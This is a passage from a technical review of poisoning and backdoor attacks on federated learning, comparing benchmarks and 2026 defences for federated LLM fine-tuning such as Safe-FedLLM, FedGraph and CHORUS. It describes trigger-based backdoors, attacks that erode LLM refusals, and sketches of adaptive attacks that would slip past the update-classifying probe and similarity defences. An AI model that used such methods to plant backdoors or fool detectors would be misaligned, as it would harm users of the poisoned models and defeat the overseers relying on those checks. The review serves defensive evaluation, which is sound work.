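| SignGuard | 72.2% | 95.5% | 54.7% | 74.2% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 73.4% | 81.1% | 41.5% |

FoolsGold beat SignGuard under FedSGD but lost to it under FedOpt, so testing only one algorithm could have led someone to recommend either defence. With uneven data, FoolsGold was second only to FLTrust under FedSGD but fell below the plain average under FedOpt. It did not run on CIFAR-10 with the chosen settings.

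The ranking was steadier for data poisoning. FLAME, Multi-Krum, Krum, Bulyan (a combination of Krum and a trimmed mean) and SignGuard took the top five places under both algorithms. Zhang and colleagues ranked the defences by adding the share of clean accuracy each one keeps to one minus the attack success rate, for a maximum score of 2. A defence that keeps all of the accuracy and lets 25% of attacks through scores 1.75, as does one that keeps 80% of the accuracy and lets 5% through, though an operator would hardly regard the two as equivalent.

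Uneven data weakened almost every defence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no method was robust to either kind of poisoning on such data. FLTrust was the only rule to average about 80% accuracy under model poisoning.

#### Simple attacks that worked

Some attacks that Khan and colleagues would call naive were among the most damaging in FLPoison. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced average accuracy across the defences from 71.2% to 50.3%, and sign flipping reduced it to 54.2%. ALIE, which is designed to stay within the range of honest updates, reduced it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to ALIE's automatically chosen strength, which was too low for this dataset.

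A sophisticated attack with the wrong settings can be weaker than random noise, but this doesn't mean that simple attacks are enough for a test. An average over 17 defences includes several that noise defeats easily, and a real attacker needs to defeat only the one in use. FLPoison includes an attack designed against Krum but applies it to all the defences, so most were not tested against an attack designed for them.

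When the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48% of 50 clients on MNIST, Krum's accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35 points, while that of FLTrust and DnC fell by about one point. The 48% setting has 24 attackers, slightly more than Krum's guarantee covers.

### BackFed: backdoors with random participation

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) focused on backdoors and tried to use one threat model for all experiments. The attacker controls 10% of clients, which can share information and train however they like. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates. The server is trustworthy and sees every update, but has no clean data, which excludes FLTrust. In the main tests, the server picks clients at random, and malicious clients attack whenever it picks them.

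On the image datasets, the model first trains without attackers until it converges. The attack then runs for 300 rounds, and training continues for another 300 to show how long the backdoor lasts. The main measure is the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. It trains several simulated clients in parallel, which made it more than seven times as fast as FLPoison in a test with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10. Speed is important because researchers who can complete only a few runs have to leave out settings or repetitions.

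#### How the attack pattern changed the results

Dao and colleagues compared repeated attacks with a single-shot attack, in which all malicious clients take part in one round and enlarge their updates. Each cell gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for a fixed trigger pattern.

| Rule | Repeated attack | Single-shot attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
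| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 11.3% | 0.0% |

The rankings of Krum and the trimmed mean nearly reversed between the attack with enlarged updates and the repeated attack. Enlarged updates are easy to trim, but Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, so it can select a malicious one when several lie close together. In the repeated attack, malicious updates differ only slightly from honest ones, and the trimmed mean left the backdoor stronger than plain averaging did.

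RLR reverses the server's update to a parameter when too few clients agree on the direction of the change. It did well in both tests, but in a separate FEMNIST run without attackers, a model trained from scratch with RLR reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg, 68.2% for Krum, 54.1% for the median and 10.2% for FoolsGold. A model that has learned little may also be less able to learn a backdoor, so RLR's attack success rates need to be read alongside its accuracy.

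FLAME performed very differently in BackFed than in FLPoison. Against the repeated attack on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 84.2%, compared with 58.2% for FedAvg. In rounds with attackers, only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious, so it mostly discarded updates from honest clients. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the change. FLPoison includes every client in every round, while BackFed draws 10 of 100, which gives an average of one attacker per round and none in about a third of rounds. BackFed also starts the attack on a finished model. No experiment isolates the cause.

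The ranking of defenses again depended on the dataset. DeepSight, which looks for malicious clients by examining the structure and outputs of their models, identified 10.4% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum identified 83.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 26.3% on FEMNIST, even though the server was given the number of malicious updates to expect in each round.

#### Triggers that fool a clean model

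IBA, a backdoor attack whose trigger the attacker optimises during training, reached 100% success against almost every defence on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum removed 81.8% of the malicious updates but didn't lower this rate. Dao and colleagues' explanation is that the optimised triggers fooled the clean model on up to 60% of test images even before poisoning, because they exploit features that it associates with the target class.

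Much of IBA's apparent success therefore comes from a weakness in the classifier rather than a backdoor, and no aggregation rule can filter out a weakness that exists without attackers. IBA also isn't an adaptive attack on the defence, because the attacker in BackFed's threat model knows nothing about the aggregation rule.

#### Errors in published attacks

The code for published attacks contained mistakes as well. The official version of A3FL, another attack with an optimised trigger, allowed pixel values that can't occur in a real image, and correcting this made the attack much less effective. The evaluation of Neurotoxin used the same data for poisoning and testing. Most implementations added the trigger after preprocessing the image, although a real attacker has to add it before.

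Some attacks also depended on favorable timing. The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger among several clients, and its designers assumed that these clients would take part in the same rounds. When clients were selected at random, its success rate was 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for an undivided trigger of the same size.

#### The language tasks

BackFed includes two language tasks with data naturally divided by user. One uses ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, to classify tweets as positive or negative, with 660,120 users as clients. The other trains a recurrent network to predict the next word in Reddit comments from 83,293 users. The attackers enlarged their updates and used a fixed phrase as the trigger. On Reddit, they aimed to make the model continue "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

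Attack success stayed above 95% in both tasks during the attack and for 200 rounds after it stopped. The tweet classifier's accuracy dropped by more than 3% at the start of the attack. These results show that a backdoor can last in a small language model, but they can't be used to rank defences, because the comparisons of defences above used images. The tweet task has only two labels, so a clean classifier would also label many tweets positive, and a 95% success rate overstates the attack's effect.

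### The case that attacks are overrated

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined the conditions under which researchers had tested attacks. They focused on the cross-device setting and objected to three common assumptions in particular:

- **Too many attackers.** Some studies need 20–50% of clients to be malicious. Chen and colleagues consider 1–10% realistic, because taking over many devices is expensive.
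- **Guaranteed participation.** Some studies place a fixed number of attackers in every round, although real servers choose clients at random.
- **Knowledge of honest updates.** Some attackers see what honest clients send before they choose their own updates. In practice, waiting for the slowest client could make them miss the deadline.

They illustrate guaranteed participation with a server that draws 10 of 100 clients each round. An adversary would need about 70 of the clients to have a 99% chance of at least four attackers in a round. They also calculate that a given client has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row.

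The second calculation makes attacks look harder than they are, because an adversary with ten clients doesn't need the same one in every round. At least one of the ten takes part in 67% of rounds, so the chance that at least one is present in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%. Many attacks don't require consecutive rounds either, as the repeated attacks in BackFed show.

Chen and colleagues built a framework called TFLlib to compare attacks on image, text and tabular data under idealised and practical conditions. In the practical conditions, the server uses FedAvg without a defence, clients have different computing power, and some fail to deliver their updates. Attackers in this setting don't enlarge their updates and can see only the updates of other malicious clients. For backdoor attacks, TFLlib reports the average success rate over the last 10% of rounds and how much it varied.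 If the rate alternates between 95% and 15%, the average is 55%, whereas the final round alone would give either 95% or 15%.

Their main finding is that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning. Under practical conditions, the attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked consistently strong either became less effective or damaged the model's ordinary performance, which would make them easier to notice.

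What counts as "practical" is partly a matter of judgement, however. The practical runs divide data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, so clients' data differ less than in FLPoison or BackFed, which use 0.5. The choice to test without defences is based on a survey of 14 federated learning platforms, which lists robust aggregation for only three. The survey misses at least one case. It lists no such protection for FedML, although Han and colleagues had added a module of defences to that library in 2023.

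### Overrated defences and overrated attacks

The findings of Khan and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are compatible because they concern different questions. A defence can be much weaker against a capable attacker than published tests indicate, even though such attackers are rarer or weaker in practice than researchers assume. The audit by Khan and colleagues found evidence of both, since FLDetector failed against an attack designed for it, and plain averaging needed no defence when fewer than 2% of Stack Overflow users were malicious.

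The type of federation determines which finding matters more. Controlling even 1% of clients is hard among millions of phones, but in a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member already makes up 10%. It is also realistic there to assume that the attacker always participates. Assuming that the attacker knows other members' updates is still a strong assumption, unless the server reveals them.

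The safety attack by Ye and colleagues usefully tests the sceptical position. Their run with one attacker among ten clients meets most of Chen and colleagues' conditions for a practical attack, and the safety rate still fell considerably. This is one result from a small federation without unreliable devices, but it gives little reason to expect safety attacks to fail under realistic conditions.

### What carries over to language models

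Tao and colleagues found that FLAME helped far more on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama3.1-8B. This is direct evidence that results for large language models also depend on the setup, and it adds the base model to the sources of variation that the image benchmarks identified.

The argument for testing against adaptive attacks also applies to LoRA updates. If a defence relies on a score that attackers can calculate or imitate, they can try to keep that score normal while they train for harmful compliance. The experiments on images don't show how much harm they could still do under this constraint. The attackers in the design by Ye and colleagues don't attempt this, so FLAME's success on Qwen2.5-7B was against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

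The defence rankings should be applied only to classifiers. FLAME was among the best defences in FLPoison but worse than no defence in BackFed's main CIFAR-10 test, so the order isn't stable even between two image benchmarks. The size of an accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 also has no fixed relation to a change in refusals, and none of these four studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Their text experiments used small recurrent networks or classifiers with fixed labels.

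LoRA also reduces the storage needed to keep clients' past updates. Khan and colleagues estimated that FedRecover needs about 200 GB to store the clients' updates from one MNIST experiment. A LoRA update in the Llama3.1-8B experiments by Tao and colleagues takes up only about 14 MB as 32-bit numbers, so storing updates from 100 rounds with three clients each would take about 4 GB. But random participation remains a problem for defences that use past updates. When the server draws three of ten clients, each client misses 70% of rounds on average, so FLDetector would usually lack the previous update it needs for its prediction.

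## Defences of 2026 and why their results cannot be ranked

In 2026, several groups published defences designed for federated language models rather than adapted from image classifiers. Most report much better protection than Krum or FLAME, on models with seven or eight billion parameters. But each group chose its own attack, data and measures. When two groups tested the same older defence, their results often conflict.

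### A classifier for LoRA updates

Ye and colleagues compared client updates with one another and found no clear groups of honest and malicious ones. Tao and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. They released this method, Safe-FedLLM, in January 2026 and presented it at the ACL conference in July.

The classifier, which they call a probe, is a logistic regression. Its input is the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices since local training began, written as one long vector and scaled to length 1. Its output is

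$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the scaled vector, $a$ and $c$ are numbers the probe learns from the examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An update counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8. Because of the scaling, an attacker cannot change the score by enlarging its update. The count of 3.41 million trainable parameters on Llama3.1-8B matches LoRA applied to two attention matrices per layer. If that is the setup, the vector would have 40,960 entries, about 1.2% of the whole update.

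Safe-FedLLM has three variants, which turn the probe's scores into a weight for each client in different ways:

| Variant | What the probe examines | Client's weight factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | The update after each of the ten local steps | Share of steps judged honest, with older rounds counting less |
| Client-Level | The final update only | One minus a calibrated score, averaged over the client's rounds |
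| Shadow-Level | Each step of a second set of LoRA matrices, which the client trains only for this check | $(1-\rho)^7$, where $\rho$ is the share of steps judged malicious |

The server multiplies each client's FedAvg weight by this factor. If the factors in a round average less than 0.2, it discards the round and keeps the previous model.

Shadow-Level penalises flagged clients much more heavily than Client-Level. One flagged step out of ten reduces a client's factor to 0.48, and five reduce it to 0.008. Under Client-Level, the factor never falls below 0.13, even when the probe classifies a client as malicious with full confidence. If a round contains two attackers at that minimum and one client classified as honest with full confidence, the attackers still make up 21% of the average, down from 67% without weighting.

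The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes during training, so Step-Level and Client-Level freeze the factors after round 20 for the remaining 80 rounds. Shadow-Level does not need to do this because its extra matrices stay separate from the shared model. However, those matrices double GPU memory use from 20.62 GB to 41.24 GB. Each of the three variants adds about five minutes to a training run of 2 hours and 35 minutes.

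### What the probe had seen, and the attackers it did not face

Tao and colleagues trained the probe on updates from simulated clients, using the first ten rounds of a run in which half the clients were malicious. They excluded the first 4,000 examples of each honest dataset and the first 2,500 of each attack dataset. Those are the most examples that eight honest and five malicious clients, respectively, can hold, so the probe was probably never trained on the test clients' examples.

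However, the probe's training examples evidently came from other parts of the same four datasets. Its training therefore relied on knowing what kind of data the attackers would use, which a real server would not know. The probe could have learned to distinguish the datasets instead of distinguishing harmful from harmless training. For instance, if the attack examples were usually shorter, a detector of short examples would have done well. Tao and colleagues report no test with attack data from a dataset the probe had not been trained on, or with honest clients whose data were unlike its training examples.

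With Llama3.1-8B on this familiar data, Client-Level caught every malicious update in all 16 combinations of data and attacker share, but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17.2% of honest ones. Shadow-Level caught at least 99.35% of malicious steps and wrongly flagged at most 0.57% of honest ones. The percentages are consistent with 60 client updates per setting, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds, so they describe the period when the probe works best.

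Tao and colleagues also report no adaptive attack, although the design suggests several. An attacker facing Step-Level or Client-Level could train honestly for 20 rounds and then attack with full weight for the other 80. It could also send honest first-layer matrices and put the harmful training into the other layers. An attacker facing Shadow-Level could train the extra matrices on ordinary conversations and the real ones on harmful answers, because the client trains both and Tao and colleagues describe no way for the server to check. Nobody has measured how much damage these attacks would do, but they require little more than knowledge of the published method.

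### How far the Safe-FedLLM results can be trusted

The table shows results with 30% attackers and BeaverTails as the attack data. Each cell gives the keyword safety rate and the MD-Judge safety rate in per cent, followed by MT-1.

| | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 90.77 / 75.77 / 2.72 | 84.81 / 53.85 / 4.17 | 97.69 / 96.15 / 5.14 |
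| FedAvg | 51.73 / 14.81 / 3.18 | 49.42 / 7.88 / 3.95 | 60.77 / 44.23 / 5.15 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 / 20.58 / 2.96 | 45.96 / 4.42 / 4.30 | 72.88 / 59.04 / 5.16 |
| DnC | 60.00 / 16.92 / 2.95 | 48.65 / 6.35 / 4.13 | 80.58 / 67.12 / 4.58 |
| FLAME | 52.50 / 18.46 / 3.03 | 43.46 / 5.96 / 3.89 | 77.88 / 61.15 / 4.45 |
| Step-Level | 88.85 / 76.35 / 3.07 | 80.58 / 52.50 / 3.02 | 70.38 / 58.46 / 5.04 |
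| Client-Level | 84.42 / 65.96 / 3.05 | 82.12 / 54.81 / 3.95 | 69.04 / 56.73 / 5.14 |
| Shadow-Level | 91.92 / 77.12 / 3.20 | 79.42 / 51.35 / 4.10 | 97.88 / 96.92 / 5.17 |

Shadow-Level returned safety to within 6 points of the clean baseline in every setting, including those with MaliciousGen. The other two variants did nearly as well on Llama3.1-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails they were less safe than Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME. DnC and FLAME were safer there but lost about 0.6 points on MT-1. The main text omits the safety comparison with these older rules. Its table for Qwen2.5-7B lists only the three new variants, and the older rules appear in an appendix.

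#### Reversals and sampling error

Multi-Krum raised the keyword safety rate by 8.5 points when honest clients had LMSYS-Chat data, but lowered it by 3.5 points when they had WildChat data. Under the MaliciousGen attack, it raised the rate by 8.9 points with LMSYS-Chat data and lowered it by 1.9 points with WildChat data.

Some of these differences could be chance. The percentages again fit 520 AdvBench requests. For two models with safety rates near $p$, each tested on $n$ requests, the 95% margin for the difference is roughly

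$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 520 requests, the formula again gives a margin of about 6 points at a rate of 50%, and 4.5 points at 84%. The gains on LMSYS-Chat exceed the margin, which is good evidence that Multi-Krum helped with that dataset. The losses on WildChat do not, so the evidence that it did harm there is weak. The formula is somewhat cautious here because all models answered the same requests, but a more precise test would need the result for each request.

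FoolsGold's effect reversed more clearly when only the attackers' data changed. On Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat, it raised the MD-Judge rate from 44.23% to 60.96% when the attackers used BeaverTails, but lowered it from 31.35% to 23.85% when they used MaliciousGen. Both changes exceed the margin.

Repeated clean runs show another source of error. The tables list each clean baseline twice, once for each attack dataset, but the two runs should be identical because neither involved attackers. On Llama3.1-8B with WildChat, the keyword rates are 84.81% and 82.31%. Both models answered the same requests, so this 2.5-point difference comes from randomness in training or in generating the answers. It is smaller than the 4.5-point sampling margin, which covers only the choice of requests, and it adds to that uncertainty.

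Attacked runs may vary even more. With LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, plain averaging's safety score under the keyword rule increased from 52.88% to 56.54% when the share of attackers rose from 30% to 40%. More attackers should not make the model safer, so chance is the most likely explanation.

#### Disagreement between the judges and between utility scores

As in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the two judges' scores differ by far more than these margins. They are 31 points apart on the clean WildChat model based on Llama3.1-8B (84.81% and 53.85%) but only 1 to 2 points apart on the clean Qwen2.5-7B models, so no fixed conversion between them can work for both base models.

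MT-1 is just as hard to interpret, because the same attack seems to improve the score with LMSYS-Chat and worsen it with WildChat. The rise with LMSYS-Chat is probably partly chance, because the repeated clean run scored 2.90 instead of 2.72, but the score continued to rise with the share of attackers and reached 3.34 at 50%. With WildChat, it fell from 4.17 in the clean run to 3.88 at 50%.

Step-Level's MT-1 scores may also contain an error. Nearly all other models based on Llama3.1-8B score around 3 with LMSYS-Chat and around 4 with WildChat. Step-Level scores 3.02 with WildChat and BeaverTails, and 4.01 with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. The same reversal occurs at all four attacker shares, as if someone had swapped the two columns. If the numbers are correct, Step-Level lost about one point of helpfulness in one of its four settings.

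The clean baseline is also sometimes the wrong target. With half the clients malicious and WildChat as the honest data, Shadow-Level caught nearly every attacker, but the MD-Judge rates were only 41.54% and 36.73%, against 53.85% and 52.69% in the clean run. After excluding five of its ten clients, the federation had half as much honest data to learn from as the clean run. The fair comparison would be a clean run with only the five honest clients, which Tao and colleagues did not report.

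### Poisoned data without malicious clients

Safe-FedLLM assumes that each client is either honest or malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every client follows the procedure honestly but some hold poisoned examples. This could happen if an attacker puts them into public datasets or crowdsourced text that the clients later use.

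They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on question-answering data over 100 rounds with ten clients. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or an artificial string such as "cf". When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread over all clients, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%. With only 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly.

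To explain why such thin poisoning works, Zhao and colleagues split the server's combined update $\Delta$ into the part $P(\Delta)$ that points in the backdoor's direction and the rest. They call the ratio of the two squared lengths the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P(\Delta) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P(\Delta) \rVert^2}$$

If the combined update has a length of 0.3 in the backdoor direction and 0.6 at right angles to it, the ratio of squared lengths is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25. Poisoned examples push the updates of all affected clients in the same direction, so they add up in the average. The ratio rises early in training, peaks, and then declines, because once the model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on the poisoned examples and they change it little. A defence that begins late may therefore detect nothing unusual.

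The ratio is a tool for analysis rather than a defence. Zhao and colleagues estimated the backdoor's direction by subtracting the clean clients' mean update from the affected clients' mean update. This requires knowing which clients are affected.

While fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed, a defence that clusters updates by their low-frequency components, kept attack success close to zero while lowering accuracy by 1% to 2%. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, was already failing in this range. All three failed once affected clients became the majority, as an honest-majority assumption predicts if "honest" means having clean data. Thinly spread poison is dangerous because it can reach a majority of clients without the attacker controlling any of them. The paper's abstract describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective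 against this threat, which is a broader claim than these results support.

### Agreement as a sign of attack

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that looks for clients whose updates agree too closely. The reasoning is that honest clients have different data and so produce varied updates, while attackers share a goal. FoolsGold used the same reasoning in 2018, but the *FedGraph* comparison does not include it.

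FedGraph draws a link between two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. A clustering algorithm looks for a group that contains more than half of the clients, and the server ignores the clients outside it.

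In one of their examples, four of the ten clients are attackers, all linked to one another, and the six honest clients have no links. Each attacker is described by (3, 0, 0.34) and each honest client by (0, 0, 0). The six identical descriptions form the required majority, so the server discards the attackers. The honest clients are grouped together because none of them has any links, even though their updates differ.

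This also explains why the method has trouble with a single attacker, whose updates have no other attacker's updates to resemble. With one attacker among ten clients, FedGraph identified 30% to 40% of the malicious updates, compared with an average of 95.5% when there were four. The single attacker was also weak without a defence, with an average success rate of about 10%.

#### Attack success with and without the trigger

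The main tests combined five backdoors with four goals. The table gives the averages over the five backdoors for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Attacker's goal | FedAvg | FLAME | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 47.2 / 44.0 | 46.4 / 42.0 | 7.2 / 0.4 |
| Give an insulting answer | 68.1 / 1.0 | 73.8 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
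| Refuse ordinary requests | 61.3 / 0.4 | 59.5 / 0.4 | 6.6 / 0.0 |
| Reverse a sentiment label | 71.6 / 45.3 | 76.4 / 40.6 | 40.7 / 40.2 |

FedGraph clearly reduced all four attacks. Chen and colleagues state that it kept attack success below 10%, but success was 10% or higher in 21 of their 60 combinations of model, backdoor and goal. Fifteen of these 21 involve sentiment labels. With only two labels, success rates of about 40% are unremarkable, and the small difference between the two columns suggests that the trigger has little effect.

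In the first row, the undefended model complied with almost as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, so the attack was in effect a general safety attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a general willingness to comply that the model acquires in training. An evaluator who measured only triggered requests would have classified this result as a backdoor.

#### Utility and adaptive attackers

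The utility results are not credible evidence of a working model. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 352.64 for FedGraph and 255,748.67 for FedAvg. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and random guessing would give a perplexity equal to the size of the model's vocabulary, which is about 32,000 for LLaMA2 and Mistral and about 152,000 for Qwen2.5. FedAvg's score is worse than random guessing for all three, so either training destroyed the model or the measurement is wrong. FedGraph's score is also very high for a fine-tuned model.

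The comparison with differential privacy, which adds random noise to updates, shows why utility matters. Standard noise reduced the success of all five insult backdoors to zero, but the model then produced meaningless strings of characters.

Chen and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but do not build one. They argue that attackers can look more like honest clients only by using fewer accomplices or less poisoned data, both of which weaken the attack. But two attackers could also disguise their updates with random changes that cancel when the updates are summed, a trick that Fung and colleagues described against FoolsGold. If this brings their similarity below the 0.8 threshold, the defence no longer links them to each other, even though they use as much poisoned data as before.

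### Testing what a model does

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning without a server. In its experiments, 16 organisations each exchange LoRA matrices with three neighbours and average what they receive. One attacker trains its model to refuse any request that contains the word "BadMagic". Its neighbours acquire the backdoor through averaging and pass it on, although they never train on a poisoned example.

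With only three neighbours, a participant has few updates to compare. The defence, CHORUS, therefore tests how each received model behaves, in two ways.

In the probe test, the receiver shows the model three example answers, one of which pairs a made-up trigger word with a refusal, then sends a new request containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even if the made-up word isn't the attacker's trigger. Receivers of the same model share their scores and reject it if a majority of them saw refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

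The movability test checks whether a model has memorised an answer. The receiver collects phrases that recur in the model's output and measures $\Delta$, the increase in each phrase's probability after the phrase appears in an example. $\Delta$ is large for a clean model, which learns from the example, but small for a model trained to produce the phrase, which already assigns it a high probability. The receiver divides the sender's $\Delta$ by its own and rejects the sender's model if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the receiver's $\Delta$ was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, a ratio of −0.07.

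CHORUS detected the attacker in every round of the main experiments and rejected at most 4.7% of honest updates. It reduced average attack success among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. With an ideal defence, which is given the attacker's identity, attack success was between 0% and 1.7%, so most of the remaining measured success under CHORUS is ordinary refusal by clean models. Utility, measured as prediction error on ordinary examples, was almost the same as with the ideal defence. Training with CHORUS took three to four times as much computing time as undefended training.

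Biswas and colleagues repeated each main experiment with three random seeds. They tested AlignIns, an earlier defence that compares the directions and signs of updates, on LLaMA2-7B-Chat with the Alpaca instruction dataset. The attack success rate at the worst-affected participant, averaged over the last three rounds, was 3.3%, 5.0% and 100.0% for the three seeds. A single seed could therefore have made AlignIns look either excellent or useless. Even without a defence, the attack's success varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 28.5 points.

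The CHORUS paper also tests an adaptive attacker, but with only one seed. The attacker knew the made-up trigger words and trained its model to answer normally when they appeared. Its neighbours still excluded it in round 5. When the neighbours re-examined it in round 15, it would have passed the probe test, with refusal rates of 0% to 16.7%, but the movability test rejected it. The attacker did not try to evade the movability test, so the result shows only that CHORUS can still work when one of its two tests fails.

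Both tests suit attacks that aim to make the model give a fixed refusal. Safety attacks like those Ye and colleagues studied produce a different harmful answer to each request, so there may be no memorised phrase to find.

### A different meaning of "harmful"

In *SafeLM*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) combined defences against data leaks, poisoning, false statements and manipulated inputs in one framework. They fine-tuned an unnamed 7-billion-parameter model with 10 to 100 clients, up to 20% of them malicious.

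Each client reduces every number in its update to +1 or −1 and encrypts the result so that the server can decrypt only the sum across clients. The server then takes the median for each parameter. A median normally requires the individual values, but when every value is +1 or −1, the sign of the sum gives the median. If five clients send +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, the sum is +1, so the median is also +1. The design can therefore combine poisoning protection with encryption.

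However, the conversion to +1 and −1 looks flawed as published. A number becomes +1 only if it is at least as large as the median of the update's absolute values, and −1 otherwise. For an update of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, this median is 0.2, so the client sends +1, −1, −1 and −1, and the small increase of +0.1 becomes a vote to decrease. If updates are spread evenly around zero, about three quarters of parameters would receive a vote to decrease.

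With 20% malicious clients, Mohammad and Bayazıt report a backdoor success rate of 6.8% for their defence, compared with 91.3% for FedAvg and 23.4% for Krum. Its clean accuracy was 98.0%, 0.2 points below FedAvg. They do not report how often a clean model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so the 6.8% has no baseline.

They also report 98.0% accuracy in detecting harmful content, measured on an adapted version of CIC-IDS2017, a collection of labelled network traffic for testing intrusion detection. The score measures how well the model sorts records into categories, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The other tests cover truthfulness, summaries and manipulated inputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 46.1%, a useful gain that doesn't measure refusal either. The framework covers more kinds of safety than the other defences,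 but none of its scores corresponds to the safety rate.

### Which results can be compared

The five studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Tao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Biswas and colleagues | Mohammad and Bayazıt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Safe-FedLLM | None; tests existing defences | FedGraph | CHORUS | SafeLM |
| Models | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen3-8B | Unnamed 7B model |
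| Clients | 10, of which 3 per round | 10 | 10, all in every round | 16, without a server | 10–100 |
| Attackers | 20–50% | None; 10–100% of clients hold poisoned data | 10–40% | 6–19% | 5–20% |
| Attack | Safety attack | Backdoor | Backdoors with four goals | Refusal backdoor | Backdoor and data poisoning |
| Judge | Keyword rule, MD-Judge, reward model | Match with the attacker's target | Not stated | List of 18 refusal phrases | Not stated |
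| Utility | MT-1 | Question-answering accuracy | Perplexity and three text-similarity scores | Prediction error on held-out examples | Classification accuracy |
| Main baselines | FedAvg and seven robust rules | Krum, FreqFed, FoundationFL | FedAvg, FLAME, FreqFed | No defence, AlignIns, ideal defence | FedAvg, Krum, signSGD |

The studies can even score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Tao and colleagues count a refusal as a success for the defence because their requests are harmful, while Biswas and colleagues use ordinary requests and so count a refusal as a success for the attacker. A model that refused everything would have a perfect keyword safety rate in the first study and an attack success rate of 100% in the second.

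Safe-FedLLM and FedGraph share a base model (Qwen2.5-7B), a source of harmful requests (AdvBench) and a baseline (FLAME), but FLAME performed differently in the two setups. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, it reduced the share of harmful requests without a recognised refusal from an average of 41% to 24%. In those by Chen and colleagues, average attack success was 32% with and without FLAME. The attacker share, the learning rate and the number of clients per round all differed, and Chen and colleagues also took training examples from AdvBench. FedGraph's advantage over FLAME therefore cannot be compared with Safe-FedLLM's, because FLAME was much less effective in one of the studies.

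The FedGraph paper and the study of thinly spread poison both tested FreqFed, and their results conflict too. Zhao and colleagues found that it kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 53% to 94% for insulting answers on LLaMA2-7B-Chat when 40% of clients were attackers. Honest clients had similar data in Zhao's study but varied data in Chen's. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster of similar updates, so it may have discarded the varied honest updates and kept the attackers'. In the FedGraph experiments, it wrongly rejected about half of the honest updates.

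FedGraph and CHORUS had the most similar tests. Both used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Alpaca instructions and a refusal backdoor triggered by "BadMagic". Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 50% of triggered requests in the FedGraph experiment and on an average of 48% in the CHORUS experiments. FedGraph reduced this to 0% and CHORUS to 1.85%.

This difference does not show that FedGraph is the better defence. Its test had 100 requests, and zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even the ideal defence in the CHORUS experiments scored 1.67%. The similar starting points also came from different attacks, with four attackers among ten clients for FedGraph and one among 16 for CHORUS. FedGraph's detection was weakest against a single attacker, and a participant with three neighbours could not collect the ten updates that FedGraph compared in each round.

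Comparing a new defence with its baselines within a study is still informative, because all of them were tested against the same attack on the same model. For example, the Safe-FedLLM results on Llama3.1-8B leave little doubt that the probe beats the older rules against attackers whose data it was trained to recognise.

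## What privacy rules prevent an evaluator from seeing

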